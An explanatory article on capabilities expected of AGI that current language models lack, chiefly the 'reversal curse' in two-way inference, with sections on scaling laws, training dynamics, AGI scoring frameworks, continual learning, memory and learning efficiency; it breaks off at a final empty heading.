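# Capabilities expected of AGI that current AI systems lack, and how they might arrive

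## What a missing capability is, and three ways it could arrive

In 2023 the language model GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it did not answer "Tom Cruise". *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses these questions to illustrate a wider failure, in which a language model learns from sentences of the form "A is B" but cannot answer questions that need "B is A". GPT-4 sometimes named Cruise when the question was worded differently, but Berglund and colleagues expected it to fail reliably on less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's.

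Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a system that can do most of the cognitive work people can do. A missing capability is something people expect of AGI that current systems do not do, or do not do reliably. Two-way inference was a missing capability in 2023, because most people who expect AGI would expect it to use a fact in both directions, and the systems of the day could not do so reliably. Whether an ability counts as missing depends on the definition of AGI, and definitions differ. A definition that requires only good performance on a list of office tasks may leave out two-way inference, while one that requires a system to learn new facts as a person does would make it one of the most important requirements.

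Calling a capability "missing" is also a judgement about outputs, since a test can only establish that the ability doesn't appear in them. Berglund and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict what people would write, which is not always what is true, so a model trained on "A is B" could in principle have inferred "B is A" and still not produce it when prompted.

### Gao's argument

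Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, on 23 September 2023. In a comment under the post, Leo Gao, an AI researcher at OpenAI, set out the question of how a missing ability might arrive.

Gao takes the reversal curse to be one case of a broader class of poor generalisation in language models. He argues that a limit in present machine learning does not imply that machine learning is the wrong approach to AGI, that AGI is far away, or that AGI will share the limit. Some readers of the paper instead took the curse as proof that language models lack something AGI must have. Both sides accept the failure and think AGI would not have it, but they disagree about how much one can infer about later systems from a failure in one kind of system.

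He then says that AGI will do some things that current systems do not, partly because current systems are in some ways a poor guide to it. If you tell an AGI that A is B, Gao writes, it will probably also know that B is A. The case for that "probably" rests mostly on people. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was, and Berglund and colleagues call this so basic a form of generalisation that it seems trivial. (The comparison is not perfectly secure. One of the paper's authors remarked in the same thread that humans seem to suffer from a version of the curse too, though it matters less because of how people learn facts.)

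Gao writes that the ability "does not necessarily have to be a property that gradually emerges" and that a scaling law can forecast. It could instead come in a phase change, meaning a sharp gain over a short stretch of training or a small increase in scale. It could also come from an algorithmic innovation (a new architecture, training objective or training method).

Gao claims only that these routes are possible. He doesn't estimate their probabilities or give evidence for one over another, so his comment can't settle which route two-way inference or any other ability will take. It does show that an ability could still arrive even if there is no upward trend in the data. This interested Gao for safety reasons, because an alignment method that works only because models fail at something may stop working when they no longer fail at it.

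Gao also doubts his own starting point, because people may be wrong about which abilities AGI will have that current systems lack. He thinks an important lesson of the GPT models is that systems with failures like this one can still be surprisingly useful. If he is right about a particular ability, AGI could arrive without it, and the route by which that ability arrives would matter much less. In the Berglund thread, one of the paper's authors gave this doubt some support, pointing out that nobody had noticed the reversal curse before, which suggests that it was not a major impediment, and that training text states many facts in both orders anyway.

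Famous facts appear in both orders, but a fact that is new or specific to one workplace may appear only once, in one order. A system that does most of people's cognitive work would encounter such facts constantly. GPT-4's usefulness in 2023 shows that a great deal of work doesn't depend on storing these facts well, but it doesn't show how much work does.

### Weights and context

Gao's phrase "if you tell the AGI" can mean two different things, and understanding the difference requires some knowledge of how a language model learns.

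GPT-3, Llama-1 and the other models in which Berglund and colleagues demonstrated the curse are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes an error, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 1, the error is zero; at 0.5 the error is about 0.69, and at 0.01 about 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text.

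The model learns a fact because it makes some text easier to predict, not because anyone enters it. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains the model to produce her name after his, but not the reverse.

The parameters are also called weights, and a fact that the model learned in training is "in the weights". A fact can also be "in the context", meaning that it is in the text the model is currently processing: the user's prompt, any accompanying documents, and whatever the model has written so far in its reply. Processing a prompt doesn't change the weights, so a fact that was only in the context is no longer available to the model once that text is removed.

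Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could infer "B is A" from "A is B" when "A is B" was in its context. It failed when the fact was only in its weights, so the model had the logic but lacked a way of applying it to facts stored there. One of the paper's authors, replying to Gao, called the two cases in-context and out-of-context reasoning, and suggested that models can be human-like in the first without being so in the second.

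On one reading of Gao's sentence, the ability already existed in 2023, because a user could type "A is B" into a prompt and get "B is A" back. It was missing if telling a system something means leaving a lasting record that the system can use in either direction. Another commenter in the Berglund thread found it odd that there is no good way to tell a language model a fact so that it remembers. Prompts do not persist, and extra training on a fact works poorly without many paraphrases of it. People usually remember a fact they hear, so the word "tell" may make this problem easy to miss.

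### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or the computing power spent on training it. A common form, which researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022 in their work on a model named Chinchilla, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the average prediction error on text that the model has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The other five symbols are constants, which researchers find by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results. (The A and B of the formula have nothing to do with the A and B of "A is B".)

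E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the error added by the model's finite size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the error added by having finite data, and it shrinks as D grows. Returns diminish as models grow. If a were 0.3, making the model ten times larger would roughly halve the second term, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase.

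Two limits of the formula bear on Gao's argument. The first is that L averages over all kinds of text. Sentences that call for a reversed fact are a small part of that text, so L can fall smoothly for years while accuracy on reversed questions stays at zero, jumps, or climbs. Forecasting a particular ability from a scaling law also requires predicting performance on that ability from average error, and that prediction can fail even where the law holds up well.

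A scaling law's constants also depend on how the models are built and trained. A new architecture or training objective may change them, and then the old fit no longer applies. Scaling laws forecast only the results of scaling up existing methods, so they can't predict inventions.

### Telling the routes apart

Suppose researchers train a series of models by one method, each ten times the scale of the last, and test them all on the same questions. The figures below are invented and only show the shapes each route would produce.

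| Route | Scale 1 | Scale 10 | Scale 100 | Scale 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual improvement | 8% | 21% | 35% | 48% |
| Phase change | 1% | 1% | 2% | 71% |
| Algorithmic innovation: old method | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Algorithmic innovation: new method | 62% | 64% | 66% | 67% |

Improvement counts as gradual if someone who had seen only the first three scores could have drawn a line through them and come close to the fourth. The line has to be fitted before the larger model arrives, so a rising curve alone is not enough to pass this test.

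Under a phase change, the same exercise gives a fourth score of perhaps 2 or 3%, which is far too low. Four points are too few to establish the route. They are a factor of ten apart in scale, and testing models in between might show that the apparent jump is a quick but steady climb. A test that gives no credit for partial progress can also hide a slow build-up. A phase change can also occur within a single training run, in which case the horizontal axis of the graph is training time and the model's size stays fixed.

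On a plot of performance against scale, an algorithmic innovation appears as a gap between the lines for the old and new methods at the same scale. The shape of either line matters much less. To show that the innovation produced an ability, researchers have to train models by both methods on comparable data with comparable computing power, and find the ability only in the models trained by the new method. Otherwise, if the new method also used ten times the computing power, they could credit it with an improvement that came from scale.

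In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3 models scored close to 0% on reversed questions at both 350 million and 175 billion parameters, a 500-fold range. This flat line counts against gradual improvement, at least for the models and sizes they tried. It does little to separate a phase change from the need for a new algorithm, because a line that is about to jump looks the same as one that will never move. More flat results can't refute the phase change either, since its defenders can always place the jump just beyond the largest model so far. The case for a new algorithm is easier to test, because someone can build the algorithm and see whether it works.

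Some changes are hard to classify as either more of the same or a new algorithm. One commenter on the paper asked why trainers should not reverse some of the training text, so that the model also practises predicting what came before. Another agreed that this ought to work, but thought it would sidestep the puzzle, because the model would have seen both directions and would still not be inferring one from the other. By the definition above, reversing the text is an algorithmic innovation, though a simple one, because it changes the training method. It may well supply the missing capability if people wanted correct answers in both directions, but not if they wanted a system that can infer the second direction without being trained on it.

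The routes can also combine. Scores might be stuck at 1% at every model size until a new method lifts them to 5% for the smallest models, then to 20, 40 and 60% as models grow. The ability would have appeared because of the new method, but most of its final level would come from scale. Forecasters could extrapolate the gradual trend once the method existed, but before then they would have had no trend to work from. A new method might also make a later phase change possible, or show no benefit until models reach a certain size.

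It is harder to tell how a commercial model gained a capability, because developers usually change a model's size, training data and training methods together between releases, and often publish little about any of them. If one release fails at reversed questions and the next one passes, any of the three routes could explain the difference. To tell the routes apart, researchers need experiments in which they control the training, and these mostly use models far smaller than the ones people want to know about.

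## The reversal curse: what was tested and why it happens

In their main experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about celebrities they had invented, who could not have appeared in its earlier training data. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset.) One was Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". Every training sentence about her put her name before the description, so the researchers knew that the model had been trained on the fact only in that order.

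### Invented celebrities

GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers divided the facts into three groups of 30. In one group the name came first in every sentence, and in another the description came first. Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn to connect the two orders. Each fact was paraphrased 30 times in each order used for its group, which made 3,600 documents.

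The researchers then asked about the one-order facts, using prompts that had not appeared in training. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave an exactly correct answer this often:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description word for word, which is harder than reproducing a name.

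A model could score zero and still have learned something. Training could move the correct name from the ten-thousandth most likely answer to the second, and the model would still answer wrongly every time. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that the model gave to the correct name and to a random name from the dataset, using four sizes of GPT-3 with three training runs at each size. The average log-probability of the correct name was usually between −10 and −11.5, where −10.5 is about one chance in 36,000. None of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference between correct and random names. In eleven of them the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one, so there is no hint of a weak association that a larger model might have strengthened.

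The experiment can't rule out that a model infers "B is A" but fails to produce it when prompted. However, such an inference would have to leave the probability of the right answer unchanged.

The models still failed to reverse facts when the researchers varied the training settings, repeated the test on Llama-1, or enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, with 100 paraphrases of each fact. On the larger dataset, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. Another experiment used instructions instead of celebrities. Llama-1 models trained on "Answer [question] with [answer]" answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Models trained on instructions that put the answer first ("Answer with [answer] when you see [question]") answered less than 7% correctly, which the researchers attribute to chance.

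Berglund and colleagues concede that a negative result like this is hard to prove, since some untried setting might work. But the same models could reverse a statement they were reading. When the prompt contained the sentence and three solved examples, GPT-3 scored between 96.7% and 100% at every size, including the 350-million-parameter model that had failed completely to reverse facts stored in its weights. With the sentence in the prompt, a model only has to find B and copy the name paired with it, and nearly any document gives it practice at that.

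### Real celebrities

The invented facts were artificial, and fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences is a small part of how models usually learn. For a more natural test, Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their parents. It did so 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name and asked for a child, GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time. That figure is fairly generous, because the researchers asked each question ten times and counted a single correct answer as a success. (A caption in the final version of the paper gives 28%, without explaining the difference.)

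The result is only suggestive, mainly because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 had probably read many more sentences that go from Tom Cruise to his mother than the reverse, and the reversal curse would then predict a gap like the one they found. But for any answer in the 33% that GPT-4 got right, nobody can tell whether it worked out the answer from the other direction or had read the fact stated both ways.

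The way the researchers chose the pairs also exaggerates the contrast. GPT-4 supplied the list of parents itself, so by construction it scored 100% on those pairs in the forward direction, and almost any second test would have looked worse. The reverse question is harder too, because a parent's name may belong to many people, most of whom appear in no training text, while a celebrity's name usually identifies one person.

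GPT-4's developers may also have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals, and the prompt allowed it to answer "I don't know". Berglund and colleagues therefore tested Llama-1 models that hadn't been trained this way. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so withholding answers can't explain the whole gap.

More training text doesn't necessarily fix the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency of a few words to make up most of a text while most words are rare. A rare fact may never appear in the reverse order, however large the training set.

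### Which training texts matter

Influence functions provide better evidence about ordinary training. They estimate how much the probability of a particular output would change if a given text were added to the training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

Researchers looked for the texts that did most to make a model complete "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". The most influential ones consistently had a phrase like "first President of the United States" before the name. To test whether the order mattered, the researchers wrote new sentences about Zorald Pfaff, a fictional first President of the Republic of Astrobia, and estimated the influence of each. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the meaning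 stayed the same and the name came last. Putting the name first reduced the influence considerably.

Some influence remained even then, but it came only from the string "Zorald Pfaff". When Grosse and colleagues deleted the words about the presidency from the name-first sentence, the influence did not change, so it was not evidence that the model had learned some of the fact in reverse.

The same thing happened with translation. For a prompt that required translating English into Mandarin, the influential training texts had the English first. Reversing the order generally reduced their influence by a factor of ten or more. In one example, influence fell from 0.116 to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. So the order effect extends beyond names and descriptions to a skill that models of the time performed well.

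Grosse and colleagues warn that their results estimate how a small change to the training data would affect a model near the end of its training. These estimates could miss learning that requires several parts of the network to change together, and the researchers don't rule out that models could learn to generalise across word order this way. Berglund's fine-tuning experiment has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since it measured behaviour directly but used artificial data. Both methods found the effect, even though they have little in common.

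### One weight rises and the other stays put

Berglund and colleagues only sketch an explanation. Training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. It would also make sense to change the representation of B, in case a question about B comes up later. But the update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, not on questions it might get later.

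Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) formalized this idea in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. Their simplest case is a model that takes one token as input and predicts the next. Its parameters form a grid with one weight for each ordered pair of tokens. The weight from A to B determines how strongly the model predicts B after A, and the weight from B to A is a separate entry.

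Take a vocabulary of four tokens: two entities, A and B, and two unrelated tokens, C and D. The model converts weights into probabilities by

P(B after A) = e^w(A→B) / [e^w(A→A) + e^w(A→B) + e^w(A→C) + e^w(A→D)]

Every weight starts at zero, so every token has a probability of 25%. The model now trains on the sequence "A B". For each token v, the weight from A to v changes by

step size × (1 if v came next, otherwise 0, minus the model's probability for v)

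With a step size of 1, the weight from A to B rises by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the other three weights out of A fall by 0.25. Repeating the step gives:

| | Start | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from A to B | 0 | 0.75 | 2.67 |
| Weight from B to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of B after A | 25% | 48% | 92% |
| Probability of A after B | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The calculation of P(B after A) doesn't use the weight from B to A, so changing that weight could not reduce the error, and training doesn't change it. Adding "C D" and "D C" to the training data to show that pairs can be reversed wouldn't help, because those sequences change the weights out of C and D and leave the weights out of B at zero.

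Real models represent tokens as lists of numbers that overlap slightly, so training on one pair can affect others. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by giving each token a random vector, and prove that, with high probability, the following holds throughout training:

(reversed error now / reversed error at the start) ≥ (training error now / training error at the start)^ε

Here ε is a positive number that can be as small as you like if the vectors are long enough. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the training error has fallen to a thousandth of its original value. The right-hand side is then 0.001^0.01, or about 0.93, so the reversed error is still at least 93% of its starting value. The theorem covers a training set that contains other pairs in both orders.

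They prove a similar result for a single-layer transformer. Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most other language models, process text through a stack of layers. Under their assumptions, the probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reversed answer never rises above that of a uniformly random guess.

The proofs don't extend to deeper networks, so Zhu and colleagues tested those experimentally. They trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs of entities in both orders and another 60 pairs in one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but on the missing order of the 60 pairs it did no better than guessing. The effective weights between entities were large for every order in the training data and near zero for the missing ones.

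Forcing the two weights to rise together would fix this but cause other errors. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained this way on "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John". A good language model needs different weights in the two directions for most pairs of words. To reverse facts correctly, it has to learn which relations have an inverse and what the inverse is, so that "parent of" becomes "child of".

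### What next-token prediction rewards

The grid of weights describes one small model. A more general account starts from the training objective, and applies to a network of any size. By the rules of probability, the chance that a text consists of A followed by B can be written in two ways:

P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

An autoregressive model trains on the first product, so its error falls as it gets better at predicting A at the start of the text and B after A. The second product must equal the first for any consistent set of probabilities, but training does not enforce that consistency on the model's estimate of P(A given B). *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) uses that name for cases where a model handles one way of splitting up a text and fails at another. A text of five tokens can be predicted in 120 different orders, and left-to-right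 training uses one of them.

Someone could recover the missing answer indirectly by asking the model for each celebrity's mother and noting which celebrity's name makes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" most likely. A model predicting the next token doesn't do this search. It has to produce her son's name directly from hers, and training has rewarded it only for producing her name from his.

Kitouni and colleagues tested this explanation on invented pairs of keys and values, each made of unique tokens so that overlap could not affect the results. After left-to-right training, models retrieved the value from the key 100% of the time and the key from the value 0% of the time. Models trained on biographies of 10,000 fictional people likewise scored 100% when giving a birth date from a name and 0% when giving a name from a birth date. After fine-tuning on real Wikipedia text, Mistral 7B scored 21% on forward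 questions and about 5% on backward ones. Its backward score was about the same before fine-tuning, so training on the passages had barely improved its ability to answer backward questions.

These results would also fit a model that is bad at reversing things whatever its objective. A better test keeps the facts the same and changes how the model trains. On the invented pairs, a model that Kitouni and colleagues trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens, using the text on either side, scored 100% in both directions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that on the same reversal task, Llama scored 0% and GLM, which also learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80%. This second comparison is weaker because GLM and Llama differ in other ways too, and the paper describes the objective as only one contributing factor.

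The consequences go beyond family relationships. A model might be trained on a database of footballers that lists each player's name before the position and nationality. Kitouni and colleagues expect it to recite any player's details correctly but to invent names when asked for players of a given position and nationality. They attribute a whole class of hallucinations to questions that reverse the order of the training text.

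A model could still learn reversal from an objective that doesn't directly reward it. Language models do many things they weren't directly trained to do, because learning a general rule reduced their error on the training text. That text states many facts in both orders, often within one document. A model that picked up the pattern could raise the probability of "B is A" whenever it learned "A is B". Berglund and colleagues say their sketch of the cause doesn't rule out a model that learns to store facts symmetrically. So something else must explain why models don't apply the rule to new facts after seeing so many examples of it.

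### Separate records for reading and predicting

Grosse and colleagues suggested a reason in 2023. A transformer processes the words it has read from the bottom layer upwards, and forms its detailed prediction of the next word in the top layers. When a model trains on "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the lower layers represent the office and the upper layers represent Washington. If the sentence begins with Washington, the lower layers represent him instead. The layers have separate weights, so changing what the upper layers store about Washington doesn't directly change what the lower layers store about him, or the reverse.

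In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) developed a similar idea and connected it to the binding problem, an old question in cognitive science about how a brain or artificial network combines information scattered across it into a single percept or piece of knowledge. People who read about the city that hosted the 2024 Olympics, and separately about the centre of the French Revolution, connect both to the same concept of Paris. Wang and Sun conjecture that transformers fail to make this connection when an entity is sometimes the subject they have read and sometimes the object they have to predict.

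Their example is "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone". Suppose the model has two records of each person, one for reading the name and one for predicting it. Training on this sentence connects the reading record of Tom Smith to the predicting record of Mary Stone. Answering "Who is Mary Stone's husband?" requires a connection from the reading record of Mary Stone to the predicting record of Tom Smith, and the training changed neither of those records. Storage is duplicated in this model, which keeps separate records of the same fact for separate uses. With unified storage, the model could use a single record of the marriage to answer both this question and "Who is Tom Smith's wife?"

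It also explains why examples of the rule help so little. To learn that "wife of" and "husband of" are inverses, the model has to match the Mary Stone it predicts in one sentence to the Mary Stone it reads in another. If the two records are unconnected, the model treats a pair of sentences stating the fact in each direction as two unrelated facts.

Wang and Sun add a second difficulty, which they call entanglement. A network has no separate slot for each person that it can edit directly. It builds the representation of a name from shared parts, and training can only adjust the parts. Let α and β be lists of numbers that record how strongly two names, a and b, activate each part, and suppose both names occur in the same training step. Ignoring some details of the architecture, the change to the representation of a is

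change in a = step size × [(α·α) × (the change that would help a) + (α·β) × (the change that would help b)]

where α·β means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then α·α is 2 and α·β is 1. The representation of a moves two units in the direction that helps a and one unit in the direction that helps b. If the names had no parts in common, α·β would be zero and each would get only its own change. People with similar names are likely to overlap, even though the facts about them have nothing to do with each other, and the interference accumulates as a network gets deeper.

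Wang and Sun call both ideas conjectures, but they have evidence that next-token training alone doesn't make reversal impossible. In their experiments, standard transformers learned to reverse unseen facts when every entity was a single symbol with its own vector, but failed completely when the symbols were replaced with invented two-token names, built like a first name and a surname. The success with single symbols is hard to reconcile with the theory of Zhu and colleagues, whose entities were also single tokens. The amount of training may explain the difference, since Zhu's deep model saw 280 entities in both orders, whereas Wang and Sun used between 2,500 and 100,000 and trained for three million steps. If so, the toy grid correctly describes what a single update does but underestimates what a deep network can learn from very many updates.

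The three accounts are therefore partly compatible. Left-to-right prediction doesn't directly reward the reverse answer, and an individual update leaves the reverse connection almost unchanged. A network could in principle compensate by learning the general rule, and duplicated, entangled records are a plausible reason why language models haven't. This last explanation is the least certain, because Wang and Sun worked with small models and artificial names, and nobody has shown that the same obstacle stops large commercial models.

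### Whether people have the curse too

Berglund and colleagues ask whether the reversal curse also applies to people, who are bad at recalling things in reverse too. Few people can recite the alphabet or a poem backwards as fast as forwards. If people can be intelligent despite this weakness, we might learn little from the reversal curse about what language models lack.

Psychologists have studied the effect in humans for decades. Berglund and colleagues cite five studies in which backward recall was harder than forward recall. In one of them, Li and Lewandowsky (1995) found that changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall, and they argued that the two directions depend on different mechanisms. There is some evidence that other primates also often fail to transfer what they have learned in one order in time to the opposite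 order.

The effect is much milder in people, though. They are slower and less accurate in reverse, but they can usually do it, whereas GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues know of no ordering effect in people as stark as this, and they say it is unclear how the human findings relate to the curse.

The tasks also differ. Much of the human research uses lists, such as a string of digits the participant has just heard, and the digits are related only by their order. Saying them backwards is closer to reciting a sentence from its last word to its first than to working out who Mary Stone's husband is. People can also work around the problem with longer sequences. Someone who can't immediately say which letter comes before Q can silently run through the alphabet from L until they reach Q. This is a little like a language model bringing a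 fact into its context, where the model can easily reverse it.

A closer human equivalent of the celebrity experiment would teach volunteers a set of invented facts in one order, wait until they no longer had the sentences in mind, and then ask about half of the facts in reverse. Berglund and colleagues report no such study. People would probably do worse on the reversed questions, but it would be surprising if they did no better than chance.

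## Other capabilities said to be missing, and whether AGI needs them

Two-way inference is one of many capabilities that critics say current AI systems lack. Critics also say that models don't get better at a job by doing it, forget earlier conversations, need far more examples than people do, fail to connect facts they know separately, and do very badly on unfamiliar tasks. Each criticism implies both that current systems lack an ability and that AGI would need it. Some of these criticisms are now outdated, and others may be true but not matter much.

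### Scoring a list of abilities

Most such lists include no way to tell whether a system has acquired an item. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to provide one in *A Definition of AGI*. They define an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over about a century by giving people many kinds of mental test and analysing how the scores vary together. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted human tests to measure them, and gave each ability 10 points, so an AGI would score 100.

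| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero in four areas. Anyone who listed those areas in 2023 as things AI can't do would have been wrong about three of them by 2025, when only the storage of long-term memories still scored zero. Two of the three improvements are less impressive than they look, because the version of GPT-4 tested could not take in images or sound at all.

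Hendrycks and colleagues say that their total score measures cognitive abilities, not economically valuable know-how, and doesn't directly predict automation. A system that scores 57 could be very useful, and one that scores 90 could be useless because of the missing 10 points.

Lists of missing capabilities are harder to check when they don't include tests. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. The claim about generalisation is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's seven points for reasoning about novel problems. A defender of the post could answer that those tests don't measure the kind of generalisation that matters, and without an agreed test, generalisation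 could stay on the list indefinitely.

### Learning after deployment

Continual learning means that a system keeps getting better at a job by doing it, after its developer has finished training it. A new employee who is told about a mistake in the first week can use that lesson to handle a different case correctly a month later. A language model normally can't do this because its weights stay fixed once it is in use.

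In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known case that this matters. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools from language models to help produce his show. He thought large companies were slow to adopt AI because the models lack some fundamental capabilities, which makes it hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of them, and not because of stodgy management, as some people claim. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, applied a similar standard that October in an interview with Patel, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. He said an agent should be like an employee or intern you would hire, and that current agents couldn't do that work.

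*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes AI companies paying for practice environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves. If they won't, he argues, AGI is not imminent, because people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use.

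The dilemma leaves out some possibilities. A model that has practised on a thousand programs might become good at learning a new one from its manual, which would make the practice useful even if the model's weights never change afterwards. Practice could also be worth paying for even if models did learn on the job, since a company can train a skill once and copy it to every user.

A direct test would give a system the same kind of work for several weeks and compare its mistakes on new cases at the start and at the end. Erasing what the system had retained and testing it again would show how much of the improvement came from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues test something close to this under long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. A system that retains nothing from earlier work can't learn from it. But the score dates from October 2025 and can't be assumed to apply to the systems of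 late 2026.

Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually. On his site, the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that within a year companies would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would count as progress. He thought reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. If he is right, it will become harder to settle whether the ability is "missing", because systems will have some of it.

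### Durable long-term memory

Memory is a smaller demand than continual learning, because a system could remember everything that happened last week without getting better at its work. Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory into three parts. Associative memory (4 points) links previously unrelated things, such as a face and a name. Meaningful memory (3 points) keeps the gist of a story or an event. Verbatim memory (3 points) keeps exact content, such as an address or a shopping list. A tester might ask the system for the main conflict in a film it watched last weekend, or ask it to format a balance sheet to the standard discussed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts.

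Researchers disagree about how much a zero like this should count. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability equal weight. A system that scored 90% on processing speed and 0% on memory storage would earn nine points for its speed, but he doubts that a system that can't retain information between sessions should be called generally intelligent.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) deals with the problem by changing the average. An ordinary mean adds the scores and divides by how many there are. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root:

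geometric mean of n scores = (score 1 × score 2 × … × score n)^(1/n)

GPT-5 scored 100% on the text part of working memory, 0% on sound, 25% on images and 50% on combinations of these. The arithmetic mean of the four scores is 43.8%. Their geometric mean is exactly zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. The published value is 1.9%, which matches the geometric mean if the zero is replaced with a tiny positive number.

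A geometric mean suits abilities that depend on each other, but it discards a lot of information. On a strict geometric mean of the ten main abilities, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, so the measure would show no progress between two very different systems. Which average is right depends on whether other abilities can make up for missing memory.

Reynolds writes that many models rely on massive context windows or external retrieval "to fake persistence". (A context window is the amount of text a model can process at once, and retrieval means searching stored documents and putting the results in the context.) But a user who asks for last week's grocery list gets the same list whether the system remembers it or looks it up. Calling this fake makes sense if AGI must have the abilities people have, but less sense if it only has to do the work. Hendrycks and colleagues require those abilities,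 and want to avoid tasks that a system can solve through compensatory strategies.

### Learning from a few examples

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. ARC Prize is a foundation that runs benchmarks devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, and the definition follows his view that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of experience. If two people play chess equally well, one after ten lessons and the other after a thousand, the first is the better learner, although a match between them wouldn't show it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks current systems fall far short of human learning efficiency. He told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called it "a very fundamental thing".

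Poor sample efficiency also limits what continual learning could achieve. A system might update its weights after every conversation and still need thousands of corrections to learn what a new colleague picks up from two, and the job could change before the system had learned it.

Whether a model learns less efficiently than a person depends on whether the count includes its training. A model reads trillions of tokens in training, many times what a person reads in a lifetime, so by that measure it is a very inefficient learner. The result is different when counting only what a trained model needs to handle a new problem in its context. ARC Prize measured this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions, by counting the moves a player makes to complete each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model used fewer moves than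 the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

This striking result came sooner than ARC Prize had expected. Before the games' release, its researchers had guessed that even an AI that could finish them would need substantially more exploration than a person. But moves are only one kind of experience, and the count leaves out the training data and any reasoning the model does between moves. The human median also comes from members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles.

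The result also doesn't concern learning that lasts. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on thirty paraphrases of each invented fact, and it still couldn't use the fact in reverse. A model can learn quickly from its context but slowly in its weights, so the claims that AI learns inefficiently and that it now learns better than people may both be true.

### Combining two stored facts

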